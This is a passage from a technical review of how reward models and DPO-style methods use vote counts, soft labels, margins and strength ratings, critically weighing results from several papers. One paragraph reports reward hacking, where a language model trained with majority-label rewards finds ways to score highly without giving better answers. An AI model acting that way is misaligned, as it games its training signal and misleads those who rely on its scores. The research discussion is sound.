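Control tasks offer a more direct test, because the researchers know the true reward and can measure how well a system trained on the learned reward performs. Kaufmann and colleagues trained three simulated bodies to run, walk or swim and a simulated car to merge onto a motorway. They generated 5,000 comparisons per task from the true rewards, used 4,000 for training, and ranked them by the difference in true reward between the two sequences.

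The results were mixed, and each setting had only five runs. Without added noise, the new method had a higher average final reward than the baseline in three of the four tasks. The biggest gain was on the swimmer task, at 168 against 21, but the 95% confidence interval around 168 extends about 200 points either way. On the walker task, the new method did worse, at 2,364 against 2,532.

The merging car is the best evidence here that accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters about a reward model. The new method's reward model had nearly the same accuracy as the baseline's (84.3% against 84.5%), but the car earned slightly more with it (12.1 against 11.6). The difference was larger at the highest noise level (12.4 against 11.2), where the accuracies were again almost equal. Better gap sizes could explain this, since merging requires weighing one risk against another, but the researchers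 did not report a PDC for these reward models.

### Pairs that divide annotators

If a reward model learns strength of preference from variation in binary labels, it should score two responses closer together when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences* with two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

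Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. When one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. People also disagreed because of formatting, taste in creative writing, or ambiguous prompts. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

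An even split among annotators can hide strong preferences on both sides. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other response.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some results support the idea of implicit learning, since they show that the models learned at least roughly which responses are about equally good. Models trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave their favoured response an average probability of 0.79 (a reward gap of about 1.3) when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.66 (a gap of about 0.7) when most annotators called the pair a tie.

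The models had not learned which pairs people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small gap identifies a pair with strong disagreement. Their score is the chance that a random pair with strong disagreement has a smaller gap than a random pair without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
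| Every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |

All four scores are slightly below 0.5. If the other pairs include ties, their small gaps would lower the scores somewhat. Two much larger reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref. The one with 27 billion parameters scored 0.494, and the one with 70 billion scored 0.400.

One possible explanation is that disputed responses often look very different. A model that has learned a general preference for longer answers would give the two necklace responses a large gap, even if people disagree about that question. Responses that most people call a tie may resemble each other more, which would make a small gap easy to learn.

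Zhang and colleagues got better results by changing both the model and its labels. Their model gives each response an average reward and a variance, which represents how much people disagree about it. They trained it on every annotator's judgment, including ties and the distinction between slight and significant preferences. It identified strongly disputed pairs with a score of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, versus 66.3% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels.

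## Experiments that train on vote counts

The easiest way to use vote counts is to drop the pairs with close votes, as Stanford suggests for SHP. In the baking thread, a minimum score ratio of 2 keeps the three pairs that include y1, which have ratios from 6.7 to 11.2, and drops the other three, which all have ratios below 1.7. If each comment has its own reward, the first training step moves y1 by 1.5 and each of the others by −0.5. This is a good result for such a crude rule, because it puts y1 well ahead and leaves the other three equal.

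Stanford tried the rule on pairs from a cooking forum, using the open language model FLAN-T5-xl. The model trained on filtered data was more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and Stanford saw "no real downsides". So a model can get better at judging close pairs by training on fewer of them. Noisy labels could explain this, since the label on a 15 to 14 pair is not much better than chance. But the filtered run also used at most five pairs from each post, to prevent overfitting, so the threshold may not account for all of the improvement.

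*Preference learning made easy* (2025) applies the same filter, keeping only SHP pairs with a ratio above 2. Agreement between judges can serve a similar purpose. *From Individual to Common* (2026) reports that training on preferences shared by several judges was more data-efficient than training on individual preferences.

The filter removes no pairs from the thread about shower water, where the comments score 6,018, 21 and 9, so training still spaces the three comments evenly. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of votes. A pair at 4 to 2 passes but one at 14 to 9 fails, even though the majority is more likely to be right in the second pair (85% against 77%, if the votes are independent comparisons).

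Dropping a close pair also loses the information that the two responses are about equally good. Suppose the network has learned from other threads to score y2 higher than y3 by 2. A majority label pushes the scores further apart with a force of 0.12, and filtering out the pair leaves them unchanged. A soft label of 0.516 pulls them closer together with a force of 0.36.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept such pairs in another way, by replacing the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with either of two older models that allow for ties. In both, a tie is most likely when the rewards are equal. Adding tied pairs worsened translation and summarization with ordinary DPO but not with the new versions. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the reference model.

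### From votes to a soft label

Cho and colleagues keep every pair and calculate a soft label from its votes. Their method, vote-based preference optimization or VPO, extends the earlier calculation of θ, the chance that a voter prefers the first comment. That calculation began by treating every value of θ as equally likely. VPO begins with a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is the same thing when c is 1 but makes values near 0.5 more likely when c is larger. If the votes are independent choices between the two comments, they change this distribution to Beta($v_1 + c$, $v_2 + c$), and VPO uses its mean as the training target:

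$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

The formula works as if each comment had received c extra votes. When c is 1, it gives the same averages of θ as before. For the baking pairs, these averages are close to the raw shares, so nearly all the softening comes from the shares themselves.

Cho and colleagues use the mean of the distribution instead of drawing a new θ at each training step, because the mean adds no randomness. The average push on the reward gap is the same either way.

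To find the reward gap that VPO aims for, one inverts the logistic function:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{v_1 + c}{v_2 + c} = \ln(v_1 + c) - \ln(v_2 + c)$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two numbers, each depending on only one comment's votes, so VPO's targets are those of a Bradley–Terry model in which a comment's reward is ln(v + c). With c at 1, the four baking comments have rewards of 4.62, 2.77, 2.71 and 2.30. These rewards match the targets for all six pairs. The target reward gap is 2.32 between y1 and y4, 0.065 between y2 and y3, and 0.41 between y3 and y4.

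*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used nearly the same quantity. It scored answers to questions by log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Apart from the rounding and the added point, this is VPO's reward with c = 1, divided by 0.69. On this scale y2 and y3 would both score 4, so neither would be labeled better. The paper used the scores only to decide which answer in a pair was better, so scores of 7 and 3 produced the same label as scores of 4 and 3.

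VPO can use its target in either DPO or IPO. The DPO version, VDPO, has this loss for each pair:

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the implicit reward gap, and the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p. The IPO version, VIPO, changes the fixed target for the log-probability-ratio gap $h$:

$$\left(h - \frac{2p - 1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This restores the target in IPO's original derivation, but uses the estimate p instead of the true share of people who prefer the first response. The table shows each version's target when β is 0.1 and c is 1.

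| Pair | Votes | Soft label | VDPO reward gap | VDPO change in odds | VIPO target for $h$ | VIPO change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 and y4 | 101 to 9 | 0.911 | 2.32 | 12 billion | 4.11 | 61 |
| y2 and y3 | 15 to 14 | 0.516 | 0.065 | 1.9 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| y3 and y4 | 14 to 9 | 0.600 | 0.41 | 58 | 1.00 | 2.7 |

VIPO's target cannot exceed 5, so it hardly distinguishes between large leads. For the top two shower comments, the target is 4.96, only about a fifth more than for y1 and y4. The VDPO gap for the top two comments is 5.61, more than twice the gap for y1 and y4.

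### The 2024 experiments

Cho and colleagues tested both versions on two open language models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. They started from copies already fine-tuned on ordinary examples and trained them for one pass through the SHP pairs. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The prompts came from SHP (20 from each of its 18 forums) and from AlpacaFarm, a general set of 805 instructions. A second, length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4-Turbo's bias toward longer answers.

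The experiments also included conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It uses the same loss as VDPO but gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − ε. With ε at 0.3, the label is 0.7 and the best gap is 0.85, whether the votes were 101 to 9 or 15 to 14. The table gives the win rates for LLaMA 7B, in percent.

| Method | Soft label | SHP | SHP, length-controlled | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, length-controlled |
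|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 42.10 | 28.04 | 32.66 | 24.19 |
| cDPO | 0.9 for all | 42.32 | 28.88 | 34.97 | 24.95 |
| cDPO | 0.7 for all | 48.36 | 37.95 | 52.12 | 45.21 |
| VDPO | from votes | 51.81 | 41.35 | 55.42 | 49.63 |
| IPO | none | 48.84 | 42.53 | 51.88 | 48.53 |
| VIPO | from votes | 49.62 | 47.62 | 51.69 | 49.74 |

The reported errors on the ordinary win rates are about 2.2 points for SHP and 1.5 for AlpacaFarm. On AlpacaFarm, VDPO beat DPO by almost 23 points, which is far too much for errors of that size to explain. But DPO made LLaMA much worse than the starting model, and most of VDPO's lead came from avoiding that damage. After the correction for length, none of the methods in the table improved on the starting model.

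VDPO does better than DPO on every measure, and VIPO does better than IPO on every measure except ordinary win rate on AlpacaFarm, where IPO is slightly higher. Cho and colleagues overlook this exception when they describe their methods as better than DPO and IPO on every measure.

With Pythia, DPO worked well and using the vote counts helped little. VDPO won 57.05% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons and DPO won 55.92%, each with an error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But VIPO had a larger lead over IPO on SHP prompts, winning 54.75% to IPO's 50.89%.

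The researchers repeated the Pythia experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated responses from 1 to 10. Since there were no votes, they used 2 to the power of the rating as a vote count. Ratings of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes, which give a soft label of 0.67. Each extra point of difference between the ratings adds about 0.69 to the target gap.

VDPO beat DPO 57.40% to 50.10% on prompts from UltraFeedback, although the prompts came from the training set. On AlpacaFarm, VDPO had the higher ordinary win rate (56.90% to 53.92%), but DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate (58.12% to 56.55%). Much of DPO's output was padding, such as a long essay in reply to a yes-or-no question. It therefore seems odd that correcting for length favoured DPO, and Cho and colleagues don't discuss the result.

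### Votes or any softening

With LLaMA on AlpacaFarm, a constant soft label, which ignores the votes, accounts for most of VDPO's gain over DPO. cDPO with a label of 0.7 scored 19.5 points higher than DPO, and VDPO scored 3.3 points higher than cDPO.

This fits the earlier point that DPO has no finite best gap. Any soft label below 1 provides one, and during LLaMA's training VDPO's average reward gap levelled off while DPO's kept growing. Results for another baseline, Robust DPO (rDPO) by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), support the same explanation. rDPO also assumes a constant rate of wrong labels, but it subtracts the loss for the reversed label where cDPO adds it. This cancels the average effect of wrong labels, but it also keeps the push on the gap from falling below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 when ε is 0.3, so the gap should grow even faster than under DPO. With LLaMA, rDPO won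 only 28.14% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 26.55% at ε = 0.3.

VDPO still beat the better version of cDPO by 3.3 to 4.4 points on all four LLaMA measures. This difference might come from the vote counts or from how much each method softens the labels. Cho and colleagues tried only two values of ε for cDPO, and the larger one did much better, so an even larger one might have matched VDPO. They don't report the average of VDPO's soft labels, which would show what constant label makes a fair comparison.

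With Pythia, the constant labels did worse than no softening at all. On AlpacaFarm, cDPO won 51.63% with a label of 0.9 and 49.61% with 0.7, at least five points behind VDPO. This looks like stronger evidence for the votes, until one compares it with the researchers' own test of different values of c:

| c | Soft label, 101 to 9 | Soft label, 14 to 9 | VDPO win rate, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
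| 0.3 | 0.916 | 0.606 | 49.12% |
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.600 | 57.05% |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 53.07% |
| 30 | 0.771 | 0.530 | 48.30% |
| 100 | 0.648 | 0.511 | 50.48% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. The win rate fell by almost 8 points when c changed from 1 to 0.3, yet that change moves no soft label by more than about 0.033, because every comment in SHP has a score of at least 2. Either training is extremely sensitive to small changes in the labels, or results vary a lot from run to run for other reasons.

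If each comparison were a simple win or loss, I would expect an error of about 1.8 points from the number of AlpacaFarm prompts alone. The reported errors are about that size, so they probably leave out variation between training runs. If that variation can reach 8 points, neither the 3-point lead over cDPO with LLaMA nor the 5-point lead with Pythia is good evidence for VDPO. The value c = 1 was also chosen because it did best on AlpacaFarm, which also produced VDPO's headline result with Pythia.

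A shuffled-vote control would distinguish between the two explanations. It would keep the preferred response in every pair but exchange the soft labels between pairs, so that y2 over y3 might get 0.911 and y1 over y4 might get 0.516. The average softening would stay the same. If the shuffled version did as well as VDPO, the vote counts would have contributed nothing beyond the softening. Cho and colleagues report no such control, although Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar one for *ResponseRank*.

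The length of the models' answers gives some indirect evidence that the votes had an effect. In SHP, preferred responses with a large lead are longer on average than those with a small lead, and in UltraFeedback they are shorter. The vote-based Pythia models likewise wrote longer answers than the standard ones on SHP and shorter answers on UltraFeedback. A constant soft label might also have shortened DPO's very long UltraFeedback answers, but it would not explain the longer SHP answers as easily.

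It is also unclear whether the SHP experiments included many close pairs. Cho and colleagues limited each post to five pairs but don't mention a score-ratio threshold. If they also dropped ratios below 2, the training data contained no pairs like y2 and y3, and the experiments tested only how to treat clear leads of different sizes.

### Evidence from classifiers

Research on classifiers has come closer to separating the effect of the votes from the effect of softening the labels. A classifier assigns an item to a category, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, and several people may label the same item differently. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), it is still more common to settle such disagreements with one hard label.

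*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on majority labels with training on the full distribution of annotators' answers, using three datasets of images and text. Training on the distribution gave equal or better accuracy on all three. It also reduced the KL divergence between the models' predictions and the annotators' answers by 32% on average, and the models' uncertainty followed human uncertainty more closely from item to item.

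Comparing a method only with training on majority labels has the same weakness as comparing VDPO with DPO. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this criticism of several earlier studies. Constant label smoothing needs no extra annotations, so researchers who want to justify paying for many annotations should first try a range of smoothing values and show where they fall short.

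The image experiments in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) do include constant smoothing. They use CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. Soft labels from the annotators matched the distribution of people's answers substantially better than majority labels or constant smoothing did, so at least in this setting, the annotators' answers added information that constant smoothing could not. The calibration error was 0.019 with the annotators' soft labels and 0.082 with majority labels.

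The same experiments tested whether a model can learn the distribution from individual hard labels instead of soft labels. With all the annotations available, the two approaches gave statistically indistinguishable results, consistent with the calculation for drawing one vote at a time. With fewer annotators per image, models trained on hard labels matched the distribution better in all 12 comparisons.

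The experiment included a shuffled control, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. A fall that large suggests that the shuffling also separated the photographs from their correct categories. The control therefore can't show what happens when only the degree of certainty is wrong, which is what a shuffled-vote control for VPO would test.

These annotators all looked at the photograph they labelled, whereas SHP's scores also depend on how many people saw each comment and how earlier votes influenced later ones. The benefit of soft labels from 51 independent answers may therefore not carry over to soft labels from Reddit votes.

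### Vote shares in reward models

In July 2026, Cho and colleagues published a new version of their paper in *Computational Linguistics*. Its abstract adds that VPO also works for training separate reward models, but gives no figures.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar comparison in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on four datasets with several judgments per pair, using either the share of votes as a soft label or the majority label. The table shows results for two of the datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model. RewardBench and PPE-P are public benchmarks. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

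| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, vote shares | Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares did not reliably improve accuracy, and with MultiPref it lowered the RewardBench score by 4 points, but it usually gave better probabilities. With a third dataset, PersonalLLM, the two kinds of label gave almost the same PPE-P accuracy (59.2% and 59.5%), but the average loss on the benchmark's labels was 0.73 with vote shares and 1.25 with majority labels.

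The reward models were then used in two ways, and the results match the earlier argument about when the size of a gap matters. In best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards, models trained on vote shares and on majority labels did about equally well. In reinforcement learning, which also uses their size, the language model trained with majority-label rewards soon got worse, while vote-share rewards did not lead to the same rapid decline. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to get high rewards without giving better answers.

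The researchers judged quality with another reward model, UltraRM-13b, so these results don't show what people would have preferred. They also leave the question about softening open, because vote shares produced smaller reward gaps overall, and shrinking every gap has the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. A constant soft label might therefore also have slowed the decline, but the researchers didn't include one in the comparison.

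A model can show smaller gaps overall without having learned which pairs divide people. The models in *Diverging Preferences* that were trained on every annotator's label failed to learn this. If each pair counts equally, that training has the same loss as training on vote shares.

Another limitation of a single reward is that it can express disagreement only as a small gap. Fang and colleagues instead give each response an average reward and a standard deviation. Vote shares cannot determine both, for the same reason that they cannot separate a reward gap from the noise. The researchers therefore add two labels to each response, one for whether its quality clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar.

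Suppose the low bar is at 0, the high bar is at 2, and people's opinions of a response follow a normal distribution. If 84% of people put the response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, its average reward is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more about the response.

With these labels, RewardBench accuracy rose as high as 82.1% on MultiPref and 83.8% on HelpSteer3. The labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from what those models had already learned.

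*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward models to represent disagreement, instead of using a standard deviation. It compares the share of models that score a response higher with the share of people who prefer it. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of the first response, three of five models could score it higher, each by a large gap. On four datasets, two to four models often matched the votes on new prompts noticeably better than one model did, and using more than about six brought little further improvement.

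## Experiments that train on annotators' ratings of strength

A vote count shows how many people prefer a response but not how strongly each person prefers it, so researchers have to ask annotators for that. Suppose someone had rated the baking comments on the HelpSteer scale, which runs from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and had given y1 a 3 over y4 and y2 a 1 over y3. A developer would then have to decide how the 3 and the 1 should affect training.

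### Margins and weights

One option is a loss margin. It subtracts the rating $m$ from the reward gap Δ inside the standard loss:

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

Another is a weight, which multiplies the whole loss by the rating:

$$-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The table compares them for a pair with a rating of 3. The push is again the size of the gradient.

| Reward gap | Standard: loss | Standard: push | Margin: loss | Margin: push | Weight: loss | Weight: push |
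|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 | 6.002 | 0.998 | 9.146 | 2.858 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.142 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight produce almost the same gradient, although their losses are 2.127 and 0.940. The gradients differ more at the other gaps. The weight's gradient is nearly three times the margin's at −3, where the model has the pair badly wrong, and the margin's is about three and a half times the weight's at 3.

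Unlike a soft label, neither margins nor weights give a single pair a finite best gap, because the push to widen the gap never reaches zero. They do change how far apart the gaps of different pairs end up. If each gap could move freely in very small steps, then after long training the gap for a pair rated 3 would exceed the gap for a pair rated 1 by about 2 with margins and about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) with weights, and both gaps would keep growing.

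The choice between weights and margins matters more when the model can't order every pair correctly. Take the earlier reward model with one adjustable number, $t$, which gives y1 over y4 and y3 over y2 the same lead. With two pairs like y2 and y3 for every pair like y1 and y4, majority labels gave a best $t$ of −0.69, which ranks y4 above y1. Weights of 3 and 1 give 0.41, which ranks y1 above y4. Margins of 3 and 1 give about −1.03, which is worse than ignoring the ratings. With a margin, one pair's push on $t$ can never exceed 1, so two slight preferences can still outweigh one strong preference. The margin also makes the slight preferences push harder than they would without it.

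Amini and colleagues derive a probabilistic interpretation of margins. If the perceived quality of each response is its reward plus Gumbel noise, $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ is the probability that the winner seems better by more than $m$. A margin therefore treats a rating as a minimum, so a rating of 1 means "at least slightly better", which a gap of 10 satisfies just as well as a gap of 2.

Khorasani and colleagues say that a full model of the ratings would need a boundary on each side of every category except the top one, which has no upper boundary. If "slightly better" meant a perceived difference between 0 and 2, the best gap for such a pair would be 1, halfway between the boundaries. The best gap would still be infinite only for pairs in the top category. However, they train with margins instead of this model.

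### Reward models from Meta and NVIDIA

In 2023, Meta used loss margins to train the reward models behind Llama 2, a family of open language models. Amini and colleagues report that Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the margin could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easier to tell apart.

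Meta then dropped the margin because, according to its 2024 paper on Llama 3, the improvements had shrunk as preference data grew. Reward models may learn some of the same information by pooling binary labels from many similar pairs, but a short remark about one company's data can't establish that this is the reason.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares the losses most directly. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response in each HelpSteer2 pair, using the 1 to 3 scale. The researchers filtered the ratings as in HelpSteer3 and also dropped pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

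Agreement on the original ratings was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Filtering raised it to 0.878, but much of that increase is automatic because the filter removes disagreement.

The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. The difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference rating at 0.90, so the two measures of strength largely agree. The correlation was probably higher because the same people gave both kinds of rating, one after the other. Comparisons still captured some differences that the helpfulness ratings missed: in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators consistently preferred one response.

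Wang and colleagues trained reward models with all three losses, starting either from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or from a regression model that already predicted the helpfulness ratings. They scored the models on RewardBench.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Loss margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

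The weighted loss did best both times, and the margin made little difference. The regression model scored 93.0 without further training, and only the weighted loss improved on that score.

Regression is a third way to use ratings of strength, and unlike the other two, it has finite targets. If two responses are rated 4 and 1 for helpfulness, the target gap is 3. The predicted ratings typically stay within the training data's range of 0 to 4, while the rewards from the team's best pairwise model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the same benchmark.

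Wang and colleagues suggest that margins did worse because they give a high loss to predictions that are already correct, such as the 2.127 in the first table. This is only partly convincing, because a high loss on a correct pair pushes its gap further in the right direction, and the weighted loss pushes almost as hard at that gap. They also suggest that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, and that the weighted loss gives those pairs less influence. This explanation seems more useful. If it is right, the weight may help by reducing label noise, as removing close votes from SHP may do, even if the model has learned nothing about the size of a preference.

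The advantage is also small. The researchers tried three learning rates for each loss and picked the training checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score, so they chose the models using the same test they report results on. They give one score per loss and don't report how much it varies between runs. In a separate test, restoring the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, about as much as switching from the weighted loss to the standard one.

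When they used the same three losses in DPO, the differences nearly disappeared:

| DPO version | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Loss margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend almost 3 points either way. Switching to reinforcement learning with their best reward model, which was trained with the weighted loss, raised scores far more, to 57.6% on AlpacaEval and 85.0% on Arena Hard. They didn't repeat this with reward models trained with the other losses, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the ratings.

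NVIDIA's team kept the weighted loss for *HelpSteer3-Preference* in 2025.

### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues added margins to DPO in a method they call DPO with an offset, or ODPO. It uses the margin loss, but Δ is now DPO's implicit reward gap and the offset replaces $m$. They calculate the offset from the difference between two quality scores, usually by taking its logarithm.

The logarithm changes what the method does. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each review between 0 and 2. If $d$ is the difference between two scores, the offset is $\ln d$, which is negative whenever $d$ is below 1. The first training step then pushes the pair apart with a force of:

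$$\sigma(\ln d) = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

The force is 0.67 for the largest possible difference and 0.09 for a difference of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for both in ordinary DPO. This offset therefore mostly reduces the force on close pairs, so it behaves rather like a weight.

ODPO usually reached a given level of positive sentiment with less movement away from the reference model, most clearly with the smallest dataset, of 5,000 pairs. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. This fits Meta's experience that margins help less as data grows, although 8,000 to 10,000 is a narrow range for judging a trend.

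Both of those experiments used strengths supplied by classifiers. A third, on summaries of Reddit posts, used people's ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods on 100 posts, at five settings of the randomness in the model's writing. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% stands out from an even split, and it is the highest of five results. The gain with human ratings is therefore much less certain than the gains with classifier scores.

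### Asking which preference is stronger

Because people use rating scales differently, Chittepu and colleagues propose a simpler question. An annotator compares two preferences, such as y1 over y4 and y2 over y3, and says which is stronger. The researchers call the answer a preference over preferences.

Their loss uses the gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}})$$

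Each training step treats $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference and ranking y3 above y2. The researchers also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because training was unstable without these measures.

If both baking gaps start at 0, the first step pushes y1 and y4 apart with a force of 0.5 and does nothing to y2 and y3. A comparison trains only the pair with the stronger preference. If a developer matches pairs at random, the pairs with the strongest preferences get the most training and the pair with the weakest gets none. The researchers compared random matching with a balanced version, in which every pair has the stronger preference in the same number of comparisons.

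For the main test, Chittepu and colleagues derived answers to the new question from the scores that language models gave responses in UltraFeedback. No person answered the question in any of these experiments. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with six random seeds and evaluated the results with UltraRM, a reward model also trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows the correlation between the learned reward gaps and the differences in UltraFeedback scores.

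| Method | Win rate against DPO | Correlation | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | 0.294 | 71.2% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 0.293 | 71.2% |
| Margin from scores | 61.3% | 0.343 | 71.9% |
| Weight from scores | 53.7% | 0.338 | 72.1% |
| Preference over preferences, random | 62.4% | 0.364 | 71.1% |
| Preference over preferences, balanced | 57.8% | 0.245 | 80.0% |

The correlations are some of the most direct evidence that information about strength can make the sizes of learned gaps more accurate. Random matching raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.364 without raising accuracy, so better ordering can't explain the increase. The margin of 1, which contains no information about strength, did not change the correlation.

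The balanced version shows why accuracy can mislead. It ordered 80% of the test pairs correctly, about 8 points more than any other method, but produced a worse language model than random matching. Chittepu and colleagues found that it did better on weak preferences, where a mistake matters least, and worse on strong ones.

It is less clear that the new question works better than a rating. Random matching had a win rate only about 1 percentage point higher than margins from scores, and the uncertainty on each figure is about that large. Random matching also trained on twice as many examples. When the researchers trained the other methods for twice as long, margins from scores fell to 56.1% and weights rose to 59.5%. Which of these two looks better depends on when training stops, which may partly explain why this test and NVIDIA's disagree about them.

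In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini answered the question for 5,000 preferences. The win rates were 62.2% for random matching, 56.9% for margins from scores and 50.7% for weights. Random matching had a clearer lead here, but GPT-4.1-mini's judgments may have added information that the UltraFeedback scores lacked. The correlations again don't follow the win rates. Training with margins from scores gave a lower correlation than plain DPO (0.105 against 0.117), so more accurate gaps can't explain why it led to better answers.

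The largest gain the paper reports came from a small dataset of 7,500 preferences. Random matching beat DPO 77% of the time, while margins from scores beat it 60% of the time. Random matching needed four or eight comparisons per preference to reach 77%, and each comparison is another training example. With one comparison per preference, it beat DPO only 57% of the time. The researchers tested longer training for the other methods on the full dataset but report no such test on the small one. Longer training could therefore explain much of random matching's 17-point lead over margins from scores.

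Two tests with wrong labels also gave mixed results. When the researchers flipped answers at random, the win rate of random matching fell as the share of wrong answers rose, which suggests that the content of the answers matters. They then tried a more realistic kind of error, in which close comparisons go wrong more often, and used a temperature to set the amount of error. The win rate was 56% at a temperature of 1 and 59% at 16.

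Chittepu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. But if the strengths in this test are again differences in UltraFeedback scores, a temperature of 16 makes the answers almost random. When the strengths of two preferences differ by 2 points, the answer would be right 53% of the time, and at the largest possible difference, only 64%. A method that does as well with nearly random answers must get part of its advantage from something else.

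### Margins, length and a learned scale

Khorasani and colleagues tested margins based on annotators' ratings of preference strength, using 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3. The simplest version subtracts the rating from DPO's implicit reward gap. Their full method adds a learned scale for each prompt and a correction for length.

The learned scale $q(x)$ divides the difference between the gap and the margin:

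$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{q(x)}\right)$$

The value $q$ takes the place of the noise scale in the paper's model of people's choices, but in training it works mostly as a weight. When the gap equals the margin, the gradient with respect to the gap has size $1/(2q)$. The paper keeps $q$ between 0.5 and 2, so this size ranges from 0.25 to 1, and one prompt can count up to four times as much as another at that point.

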